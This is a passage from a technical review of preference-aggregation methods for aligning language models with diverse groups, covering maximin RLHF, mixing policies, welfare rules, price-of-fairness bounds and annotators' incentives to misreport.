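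Ramesh and colleagues also include the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently and nobody has to compromise. They prove that the maximin policy is the same as the ordinary one when the policy can be any function of the prompt and group. Extra weight on the worst-served group helps only because a limited model, trained on limited data, learns some groups' preferences less well than others.

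They tested this on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as preferred and a randomly chosen alternative as rejected. Over five runs, the robust method raised accuracy for the worst-fitted country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. It did so by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly before this stage of training.

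Real people supplied the answers, but the conversion hides disagreement within each country because it treats a 51% majority the same as unanimity. Ramesh and colleagues also report that their method has no significant advantage when the groups supply similar amounts of data and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

### Mixing policies after training

The identity also lets a developer skip the joint training. With the right weights λ, the maximin policy comes from multiplying together the policies trained for each group:

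π(answer) ∝ π₁(answer)^λ₁ × π₂(answer)^λ₂ × …

This is the basis of mixing preference optimisation (MPO). Wang and colleagues train one policy per objective and then search only for the weights for mixing them. For example, if one policy gives answer P 90% of the time and the other gives it 20% of the time, the search finds weights of 0.48 and 0.52, and the mixture gives P 58% of the time.

Before taking the minimum, MPO subtracts β × log E[exp(r/β)] from each reward r, where E is the average over the reference model's answers to the prompt. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to put rewards on a shared scale, but it also changes what MPO optimises. The subtracted amount is the highest value that the objective could reach on that prompt, including the penalty, so what remains is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that objective. MPO therefore minimises the largest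 shortfall, or regret, which is one of the four conventions for comparing annotators described earlier. The subtraction removes the effect of each reward's arbitrary zero point, but the result still depends on the rewards' units.

The main test used Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three objectives. Reward Soups is a simpler method that gives three separately trained models equal weight.

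| Method | Lowest win rate, β = 0.1 | Lowest win rate, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 39.1% | 47.6% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

This comes closer to the comparison that Chakraborty and colleagues left out. Equal weights did about as well as the MaxMin-RLHF loop at β = 0.1 and better at β = 0.5, where even the model trained only for helpfulness had a higher minimum than the loop. The comparison isn't like for like, because MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models from the internet, while the other methods used policies trained directly on the preference data. At β = 0.1, every method lost to the original model on at least one objective.

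The learned weights followed the pattern the identity predicts. At β = 0.1, humour received almost no weight because the policy trained for harmlessness already scored well on it. In a separate check at β = 0.5, leaving out any one of the three policies lowered the corresponding reward below the original model's level.

MPO avoids a round of reinforcement learning, but the developer has to keep every separate policy in memory. Its formula applies to whole answers, whereas language models write one token at a time, and mixing the probabilities of each next token only approximates the formula. The three "groups" in the experiment were qualities that most people want together, so the results don't show how MPO would work for people who want opposite things.

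### When the worst-served group is small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. If the worst-served group is also small, the policy is trained on the least accurate reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority's score fell as its share of the data fell. Its score came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data, as it had in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment.

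The proposed remedy is a shared representation like those in the previous section, but with one set of weights for each group instead of each person. If both groups like short answers, the majority's comparisons help the model learn what counts as short, and the minority's comparisons only have to show how much the minority cares about brevity. The policy is still trained for the group with the lowest reward.

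Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 and on school maths problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. According to the extended version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), formulas generated all the preferences. In the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the maths problems, correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and a Socratic style that uses guiding questions for the minority.

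| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

These are the minority's average scores. Both methods fell well short of a maximin policy trained on the true rewards, which scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the maths problems.

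The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF outperformed the shared-layer method at minority shares of 15% and 20%, probably because the minority then supplied enough data to train its own reward model and sharing a layer only restricted that model. But MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower at 5% than at 1%, despite having five times as much minority data, so something besides the minority's share affected the results, possibly variation between training runs. The tests also suited the shared-layer method because the researchers gave the two groups a common preference that the layer could learn.

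The paper's theory is less convincing than its experiments. One lemma bounds the error for every group, and the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, whoever makes them. Taken literally, the lemma implies that a developer could learn the preferences of a group that had supplied no comparisons. Park and colleagues' result is more plausible, because in it the error in a person's own weights shrinks only with that person's comparisons.

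Another lemma wrongly identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own best policy is most random. Suppose group 1 has rewards of 2 and 0 for two answers, and group 2 has a reward of 10 for both. Group 2's best policy is more random, because it chooses each answer half the time, but group 1 is worse off whatever the model does. The paper's estimate of how much data maximin needs depends on this lemma, so that estimate needs repair too.

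### Evidence from 2026

No published maximin experiment from 2026 appears to use a language model larger than 7 billion parameters or to collect new judgments from human annotators, although such work may exist. *APPA* includes a minimum rule among its comparisons, but its models have at most 3 billion parameters and its group rewards are predictions from survey data.

Two other papers from the same year use real preferences but don't train a model by maximin. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trains on the human raters in PRISM and aims to make their influence more representative of the population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats protecting the worst-off as a special case of maximising welfare subject to limits on harm. It illustrates how such rules affect welfare, using people's preferences about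 kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers an alternative to maximin for services that know something about their users. Its method can treat groups differently, and it aims to serve each group nearly as well as the best single policy for that group would. Maximin gives no such guarantee to groups above the minimum. If one group is hard to please whatever the model does, maximin may do little for the others, while a guarantee for each group still requires the developer to serve those other groups well.

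The researchers tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results using the ratings of people left out of training. For each group, they divided the average rating under its best fixed lottery over the coffees by the average rating it got. A ratio of 1 means the group matched that best result, and a higher ratio is worse. The lotteries could not differ too much from an equal chance for each coffee.

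| Method | Worst group's ratio |
|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one lottery for everybody raised the population's average rating, but left the worst group worse off than an equal lottery over the coffees would have. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen different personas. The group-based method again came first, with a ratio of 1.07, but the equal lottery came last, with 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Random choice therefore protects the worst group only when no option is very bad.

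A measured gain for the worst-served group can be misleading. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines such gains from searching for better prompts without retraining the model. On one dataset of online comments, the gain from picking the best prompt was no larger than chance could produce. On a multilingual test, results for Amharic improved, but the lowest score did not reflect this because the lowest-scoring language had changed. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that was worst off at the start. The same check would suit MaxMin-RLHF, whose training loop changes its target whenever a different group becomes the lowest.

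## Training with rules short of the minimum

Unlike maximin, rules between the average and the minimum give every group some weight. To choose among them, a developer needs to know how much each step towards the minimum lowers the average reward and how much it raises the worst-off group's reward.

### What a step towards the minimum can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis named this loss the price of fairness in 2011. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) describes it as the relative loss in total utility when a planner chooses a fair solution instead of the one with the highest total. If the best possible total is 100 and the fair solution yields 80, the price of fairness is 20%.

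Their bounds assume that utilities are never negative and that everyone's best achievable utility is the same. The set of achievable utilities must also be bounded and convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable results is achievable too. With n people, the price is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash rule and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under the minimum. The same three researchers extended the result to the rest of the power family in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012):

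price ≤ 1 − min over x from 1 to n of [x^(1+1/ρ) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/ρ) + (n − x)x]

| Rule | Highest price, two people | Highest price, ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Power, ρ = 1/2 | 6.8% | 33.7% |
| Nash (ρ = 1) | 8.6% | 46.8% |
| Power, ρ = 2 | 9.7% | 56.3% |
| Minimum | 11.1% | 66.9% |

Some of these ceilings are slightly higher than the actual worst case, which is 6.7% for two people under the Nash rule. For three people under the minimum, the ceiling is 25%, which is exactly what the two-link network described earlier loses when all three connections get equal rates.

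A language model can come close to the worst case. Suppose ten groups each give a reward of 1 to their favourite answer and 0 to anything else. Four groups share a favourite, and the other six each want a different answer. A group's average reward is then the probability that the model gives its favourite. Without a KL penalty, the rules choose these policies:

| Rule | Shared favourite | Each of the other six | Average reward | Price |
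|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | – |
| Power, ρ = 1/2 | 73% | 4.5% | 0.32 | 20% |
| Nash (ρ = 1) | 40% | 10% | 0.22 | 45% |
| Power, ρ = 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.18 | 56% |
| Minimum | 14% | 14% | 0.14 | 64% |

Each percentage point of probability moved away from the shared favourite takes a point from each of the four groups that prefer it and gives a point to one other group. This ratio is the same at every step, so the Nash rule brings the other six groups 70% of the way to the maximin level, while the four groups lose 70% of what they would lose under maximin. The Nash rule also gives each answer the same probability as if the developer drew a group at random and gave its favourite.

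The bounds guarantee very little for a large pool of annotators. With 1,000 people, they allow a loss of up to 94% under the Nash rule and 99.6% under the minimum. Losses that large occur only when tastes conflict about as sharply as in this example, and groups that mostly agree would lose much less.

The convexity condition holds if the developer applies the rule to each annotator's average reward over the whole policy, because mixing two policies mixes those averages in the same proportions. It can fail if the developer applies the rule to each answer separately. The assumptions also require every annotator's reward scale to have a meaningful zero and the same maximum. Comparison data don't supply these, so someone has to set them.

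A percentage loss makes no sense for the exponential rule, whose choices don't depend on where the common zero lies. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, limits the loss in points instead. Let R be the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators under the option with the highest average. With no KL penalty, choosing by the exponential rule at a negative α lowers the average by at most |α|R²/8. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.125 at α = −1. For answers A, B and C from earlier, R is 9, so the limit at α = −0.3 is about 3 points, and the actual loss from choosing B over A is 1 point.

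### Choosing statements that a group can accept

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked real participants to write down their opinions on moral and political questions they disagreed about, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on high-quality consensus statements, then drafted statements meant to win the whole group's agreement, and the participants rated them.

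The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model that predicts how much each person will like a statement. For a new group, the system generates 16 candidate statements and predicts every member's rating of each one. It then uses a welfare function to combine the predictions into a score for each candidate, and shows the group the candidate with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues identify the welfare functions as the power family.

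Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of a prompted model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by people more than 65% of the time. The system also beat the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, so choosing statements by predicted individual ratings seems to help. The advantage over the baselines held on both more and less divisive questions.

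But the main model chose the statement with the highest predicted average, so its success is not evidence for leaning towards the worst-off. Suppose four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all four would rate another 5. The first has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, but the Nash rule would select the second. Testing whether the Nash rule finds better consensus would require cases like this one, where the two rules select different statements.

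The researchers also used the welfare function only to choose among finished drafts, not to train the model that wrote them. If all 16 drafts ignore one person's objection, no rule for choosing among them can help that person. In another test, the researchers quietly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, and those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

In 2024, many of the same researchers published a successor, the Habermas Machine. It predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule, so it never compares one person's rating with another's.

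### Five values of alpha, but no annotators

Park and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts using the exponential rule, at α = −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞. However, the three rewards they combined represented the accuracy, coverage and coherence of a summary, not three people or groups. Most readers want all three qualities, so the experiment involves no conflict between annotators. It compares aiming for a summary that is good on average with aiming for one that has no serious weakness.

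They trained on 8,585 rated summaries and printed one summary per value of α for each of the first five posts in the test set. They report no scores, so readers can judge the models only by these 25 summaries.

Those summaries show no obvious pattern. In one post, the writer complains that a parent's loud television woke them up, and all three models summarized it inaccurately. At α = −∞, where training should have put the most weight on whichever quality was weakest, the summary has the writer making a racket while asleep. At α = −1 the parent wakes the writer "by watching me play video games", and at α = 0 the summary leaves out the television altogether. The scale of the three rewards is also missing, so readers can't tell whether α = −1 was a large or tiny step from the average.

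### The same statistical rate for three rules

A rule that protects the worst-off might need more data than the average does. Zhong and colleagues prove that their error bound, at least, doesn't get worse. Suppose each of M parties supplies n comparisons, answers have d features, and everybody's rewards depend on the same r combinations of those features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

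C* × √[ (r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n ]

The bound has this form for the average, the Nash rule and the minimum. C* is large when the comparisons provide little information about the answers the best policy would give.

Quadrupling the comparisons from every party halves the bound. Adding parties helps less, because it shrinks only the middle term. In the paper's simulation, d was 24, r was 3 and M was 24. With δ at 5%, the terms in the inner brackets add up to about 44. Ten times as many parties would reduce that sum to about 20, which would lower the whole bound by about a third. For the Nash rule, Zhong and colleagues also prove that any method's worst-case error is at least proportional to √(r/n).

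The three rules share a rate because each limits how much errors in the parties' estimated values can grow. If no party's estimated value is wrong by more than 0.1, neither the average nor the minimum can be wrong by more than 0.1. The geometric mean can be wrong by more, but only by a fixed multiple, because the constant Zhong and colleagues add to every reward keeps all the values safely above zero. The exponential rule with its logarithm behaves like the average in this respect, since its marginal weights always sum to one. The same reasoning should apply to every α between the average and the minimum.

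The rules' actual errors can still differ, partly because C* depends on the best policy under the chosen rule. Under the minimum, that policy may give a compromise answer that annotators rarely saw. The proof assumes linear rewards, known parties and honest feedback.

Park and colleagues' bound for the exponential rule has a gap. Their proof uses a constant that limits how much an error in reward differences can change the differences between exponentials. They assert that this constant is finite, but it is infinite for any α other than zero. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 are as far apart as rewards of 2 and 1, but at α = 1 the exponentials differ by 1.72 for the first pair and 4.67 for the second. Comparisons can therefore determine the reward differences exactly without determining the differences between exponentials. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the zero of every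 reward in advance, so their guarantee holds only for the zero they chose.

In their simulation, they trained a policy for the Nash objective and scored it on all three objectives. On each, it came closer to the best achievable value than a pooled policy did. The pooled policy fell far short on the Nash objective however many comparisons it was trained on, even when every party counted equally. These results support keeping separate rewards, but they give little evidence about which rule to prefer. Comparing the rules would also require policies trained on those separate rewards for the average and for the minimum.

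### Weights that follow each group's record

The closest thing to a test of intermediate rules on groups of people is *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), which treats each country in an international opinion survey as a group. The setting is federated, meaning that the groups don't share their data. A central server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group scores them with its own predictor of what its members would say and returns only the scores.

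The model estimates how popular each answer to a survey question is, or ranks the answers by popularity. It gives one response for all countries, and a country's reward is high when the response is close to that country's predicted opinions.

The server has two ways to combine the rewards. It first computes a fairness index, which is 1/(1 + v²) averaged over questions, where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. Network engineers know this measure as Jain's index. If the index is at least 0.9, which for a single question means a v of a third or less, the server takes the plain average. Otherwise it uses

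log[ (1/N) × Σ exp(α_g r_g) ]

where every group g has its own α_g:

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k)/0.1)

Here h_g is a running score of how well the model has served group g. A group the model has served poorly gets a larger α_g, and the α_g sum to one.

This formula looks like Park and colleagues' exponential rule, but that rule favours the worst-off only when α is negative, and here every α_g is positive. At any one moment, the formula therefore gives slightly more influence to groups with higher rewards. For example, if eight groups have identical records, each α_g is 1/8, and a group whose reward is 0.8 on the current question has about 5% more influence than a group whose reward is 0.4.

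The protection comes from the records. Suppose seven groups have a record of 0.8 and one has 0.6, and each group's current reward equals its record. The lagging group's α_g is 0.51 and the others' are 0.07 each. The lagging group has 58% of the influence on the update, compared with 51% if the server took a weighted average with the α_g as weights. The logarithm and exponentials therefore make little difference, because each product α_g × r_g is small and the exponential function is close to a straight line for small inputs. The result is roughly a weighted average divided by N. Dividing by N shouldn't affect the comparison between answers much, because the training code rescales the rewards in each batch.

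The ratio between two groups' α_g is exp(10 × the gap in their records). The exponential rule at α = −10 would weight the groups in the same ratio if a developer applied it to their average rewards over time.

| Gap in record | How many times larger the lagging group's α_g is |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 148 |

The scheme is close to averaging when groups have similar records and close to maximin when one group is far behind. Like maximin, it can keep prioritizing a group that is hard to please.

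### What the 2025 results show

Srewa and colleagues compared their scheme with the minimum, average and maximum, using Gemma-2B and 2,554 survey questions. They conclude that it raises the worst-served groups' scores without sacrificing overall performance. Their own table doesn't bear this out. These are its figures for the ranking task when they trained and tested on the Borda reward, which gives credit for each answer in the right place and more credit for places near the top:

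| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive scheme | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The text gives the adaptive scheme's lowest score as about 0.61, the highest of the four. In the table, 0.61 appears to be the average score, and the lowest is 0.45, which is below plain averaging's lowest score. The same mistake seems to occur with another reward, which gives credit only for a perfect ranking. The text gives the lowest Borda score there as 0.53, but the table lists 0.42 for the adaptive scheme and 0.44 for averaging.

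The differences between the four rules may be noise. The table gives no error margins, and the results follow no clear pattern: training on the minimum produced the lowest minimum of the four, and training on the maximum did as well for the worst-served country as the adaptive scheme.

On the other task, estimating popularity, the paper recommends the adaptive scheme with either of two rewards, called Wasserstein and cosine. But the fairness index on those measures was already 0.98 and 0.97 before this stage of training began, above the threshold of 0.9, so the server would have used the plain average from the start. The results for the adaptive scheme and for averaging match, as far as the table is legible, so the recommended set-up seems to have been plain averaging.

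Another problem is that the Wasserstein reward is printed as a distance, so a *low* value means that the model serves the group well. With this reward, the formula for α_g would give more weight to the best-served groups. The code may have handled this correctly, and the successor paper prints the reward as one minus the distance.

### APPA and the 28% figure

That successor is *APPA*, which the same three researchers published in April 2026. It keeps the formula but raises the threshold to 0.99, so the server switches to plain averaging only when the groups' rewards typically vary by less than about 10% of their mean. Each group's record is now a moving average that keeps 80% of its old value at every update, so a reward's influence halves after about three updates. The experiments cover three small models and add a survey of American demographic groups.

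The main result is an improvement of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group. That figure comes from the ranking task, and the next table gives the group's score on it. Fine-tuning, the step before reinforcement learning, here means training the model to give the most common answer across all groups.

| Groups and model | Original model | After fine-tuning | Minimum | Average | APPA |
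|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 |

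The 28% is the increase from 0.359 to 0.461 in the first row. Fine-tuning had made that model's rankings much worse, and averaging reversed only part of the decline. The original model scored 0.434 for the worst-served country, so APPA's gain over the original is about 6%.

For countries, APPA has the highest worst-group score with all three models, which is better evidence than the 2025 paper offered. For American groups, it beats averaging by 2%, 6% and 10% but never comes first. The fine-tuned model has the highest worst-group score in two of those three cases, even though its training targeted the most common answer and included no protection for any group.

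When the models estimated popularity instead of ranking answers, APPA's advantage over averaging for the worst-served group was between 2% and 4% for the two larger models and 15% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest, on the country survey. On the American survey, Qwen3-0.6B had a higher average score with the minimum rule (0.823) than with APPA (0.780).

The minimum rule often didn't achieve the highest worst-group score, perhaps because of the distinction drawn earlier between answers and policies. In these experiments, the rule takes the lowest reward on each question separately, while the reported score averages each group's rewards over all questions and then takes the lowest average. APPA's records are also averages over questions, so its weights follow nearly the same quantity as the test does. A minimum rule applied to the groups' running averages, as in MaxMin-RLHF, would have been a fairer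 comparison.

The fairness index is less trustworthy than the scores. On the country survey, the index is 0.0300 to 0.0302 lower under averaging than under the minimum rule in eight of the nine comparisons, which cover three models and three measures of similarity. Separate training runs would rarely produce such a constant gap, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The scores measure agreement with a predictor, not with people. The same predictor supplies the reward in training and the answers treated as correct in testing, so a policy that copies the predictor's mistakes about a group scores well.

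*APPA* also says that its method achieves a better trade-off than rules with a fixed α, but the only fixed rules it tests are the average and the minimum, the two ends of the range. The analysis above suggests comparing it with a fixed α of about −10, applied to each group's average reward. If that did as well as APPA, a developer could use the simpler rule and state in advance how much priority the worst-served group gets.

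## Annotators who misreport to gain influence

The training experiments described so far treated all feedback as honest. But an annotator who knows that the developer gives extra weight to the worst-off has a reason to appear worse off than they are. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. The gain from misreporting depends on the rule and is easiest to work out when annotators report numbers instead of choosing between two answers.

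### Stating a probability for each answer

Park and colleagues propose a kind of feedback in which each annotator divides 100% among the candidate answers. Someone who slightly prefers the first of two answers might state (0.6, 0.4), which records a strength of preference that a single choice leaves out. The developer then pools the statements Pᵢ(a) of all annotators:

pooled P(a) ∝ [ Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^α ]^(1/α)

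The symbol ∝ means the developer rescales the results to sum to one. At α = 1 the formula gives the average of the stated probabilities, and at α = 0 it gives their geometric mean. As α approaches negative infinity, it uses only the lowest probability that any annotator gave each answer. To train the model, the developer draws a preferred answer using the pooled probabilities and runs Direct Preference Optimization on the result.

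According to Park and colleagues' theorem linking reward aggregation to probability aggregation, this formula matches the exponential rule with the same α. The theorem assumes that people's statements follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers, and that rewards have a shared lower bound. But the earlier example at α = 1 showed that the two methods can disagree even with this bound, and they can also disagree under the minimum.

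| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's reward | 2 | 0 |
| Annotator 2's reward | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 1's stated probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Annotator 2's stated probability | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Lowest stated probability | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Each annotator's lowest reward is 0, as the theorem requires. Taking the minimum of the rewards gives even odds, but taking the minimum of the probabilities and rescaling gives 0.69 and 0.31.

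To see why equal sums of exp(reward) close the gap, let Zᵢ be that sum over all the answers for annotator i. The Plackett-Luce model says that Pᵢ(a) = exp(Rᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ, so

Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^α = Σᵢ Zᵢ^(−α) exp(α Rᵢ(a))

This is the sum in the exponential rule with each annotator's term multiplied by Zᵢ^(−α). If every annotator has the same Z, this factor disappears in the rescaling. In the example, Z is 8.39 for annotator 1 and 3.72 for annotator 2. At α = 0 the Z values needn't be equal, because in the geometric mean they scale every answer's score by the same amount.

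The paper's proof uses a common upper bound instead of a lower one, then sets the values of −log Zᵢ equal. Even a shared highest reward doesn't make them equal. For example, if two annotators give two answers rewards of (1, 0) and (−1, 1), using the lowest reward for each answer gives the first answer a probability of 27%, while using the lowest probability for each answer gives it 31%.

Subtracting log Zᵢ from all of annotator i's rewards makes the sums equal, but the result then depends on the list of answers. If the developer adds an exact copy of the first answer to the example, the odds of the original over the second answer under the minimum rule rise from 2.3 to 3.3.

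### One annotator against any number of others

Park and colleagues give an example in which an annotator gains by misreporting. All the annotators but one state (0.2, 0.8), and the last one's honest view is (0.6, 0.4). If the last annotator reports honestly, the minimum rule takes the lowest value in each position, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to (1/3, 2/3). If the last annotator states (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4), the annotator's honest view.

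The lie works equally well however many other annotators there are. By stating other preferences, the same annotator could get any split, and stating zero for an answer rules that answer out. Under the average, one annotator among N can move the result by at most 1/N.

The next table covers the rules in between. In it, 99 annotators state (0.2, 0.8), and one holds (0.6, 0.4) but states (0.99, 0.01), the most extreme statement possible if the developer accepts no value below 1%.

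| α | First answer, all honest | First answer, with one extreme statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 20.3% | 21.0% |
| −1 | 20.3% | 31.1% |
| −2 | 20.3% | 66.9% |
| −∞ (minimum) | 33.3% | 95.2% |

The 1% floor prevents much of the gain from misreporting in this example. Without it, the annotator could reach 60% at α = −1 by stating about 0.16% for the second answer, and could exclude that answer at any α of zero or below by stating zero.

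Any rule that gives the worst-off extra influence gives it to whoever *appears* worst-off, which can include careless annotators as well as dishonest ones. Suppose five careless annotators out of a hundred state random numbers while the other 95 state (0.2, 0.8). One of the five then sets the lowest value for the first answer 67% of the time, and for the second answer almost always. The minimum is therefore mostly noise, whereas the average barely moves. Real carelessness may not be random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets was skewed in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

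Applying the rule to groups gives a lone liar less influence, because the liar is only one member of a group. But if an algorithm finds the groups by clustering, a few people who agree to give the same odd answers might form their own cluster, which maximin would protect as much as the largest one. Screening out hostile annotators has the drawback discussed earlier, since it gives whoever does the screening the power that the majority loses.

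### Charging people for their influence

To discourage misreporting, Park and colleagues propose the VCG mechanism from auction theory, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Each participant pays for the harm that their participation causes everyone else.

In the version for annotators, an annotator's dissatisfaction is the distance between their true probabilities and the pooled ones. The pooling rule picks the result with the smallest total distance. Each annotator pays the difference between the others' total distance from that result and the smallest total the others could have had without that annotator.

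Suppose four annotators state 20% for the first answer and a fifth believes 60%. For simplicity, let the distance be the squared difference, so the pooling rule is the average.

| Fifth annotator states | Result | Distance from own view | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 28% | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.136 |
| 100% | 36% | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.160 |

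Exaggerating brings the result closer to the annotator's view, but it always raises the payment by more than the annotator gains. This is because the annotator's distance from the result plus the payment equals everybody's total distance, minus an amount that the annotator can't affect. The rule picks the result with the smallest total distance according to the statements it receives, so an honest statement makes it minimise the annotator's own distance plus payment.

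However, the guarantee requires the right distance. Park and colleagues prove that each α has a matching distance for which their pooling formula gives the smallest total, but an annotator whose dissatisfaction follows some other measure may still gain by lying. For α = 0 the paper names the KL divergence, but with the terms in the paper's order, the plain average gives the smallest total, and that is the rule for α = 1. The geometric mean, which is the rule for α = 0, gives the smallest total when the terms are swapped. As α goes to negative infinity, the matching distance between any two different statements becomes infinite, so the payment scheme doesn't apply to the minimum rule, which the paper uses in its own example of manipulation.

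Payments also bring back the problem of comparing people, because the scheme assumes that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. The payments fall mainly on dissenters. In the example, the fifth annotator pays 16 times as much as each of the other four when everybody is honest, even though a worst-off rule would protect that annotator.

Charging participants makes more sense when they are customers than when they are hired annotators. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and its reward function, and the provider maximises the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group that values every answer to some degree, but not equally, can gain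 by understating the value of its least favourite. VCG-style payments remove this incentive. Sun and colleagues point out that the method doesn't extend to the Nash rule or MaxMin-RLHF, because those objectives aren't sums of the groups' values.

Exact payments take a lot of computation because the provider has to train another model for each group to find out how well the others would have done without it. Ten groups therefore need ten extra training runs. Stopping those runs early keeps the incentive for honesty but can make some payments negative. Using checkpoints saved during the main run requires no extra training, but honesty is then no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy.

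Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. Without payments, a group could raise its reward by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty was best in every case. The result with payments largely follows from the theorem, so the result without them is more informative. It shows that quite simple lies can benefit a group with real model outputs, though the provider in this test only chose among blends of models trained beforehand.

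For hired annotators, a developer could offer a flat bonus and deduct the charge from it. Sun and colleagues' theory allows this, because a bonus that doesn't depend on a person's own report leaves their incentives unchanged. Park and colleagues suggest taxes imposed by a regulator, or negative payments from the company. Neither approach would work well with ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that even contracts and test questions with known answers are infeasible when users are anonymous. Its method shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and treats their choices as a sign of how good their annotations are, which may catch careless users but not those who lie carefully.

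Other schemes reward people for information instead of charging them for influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends looking at peer-prediction methods, which pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. The simplest kind pays for agreement, so an honest dissenter would earn less. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a weighting scheme that gives honest workers more influence or pay over time. That is sensible if accuracy can be measured, but it's unclear what accuracy would mean for a preference for short answers.

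### Rules that need no payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think payments are often impractical and ask what a developer can do without them. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof with an example of two annotators and two answers.

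| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
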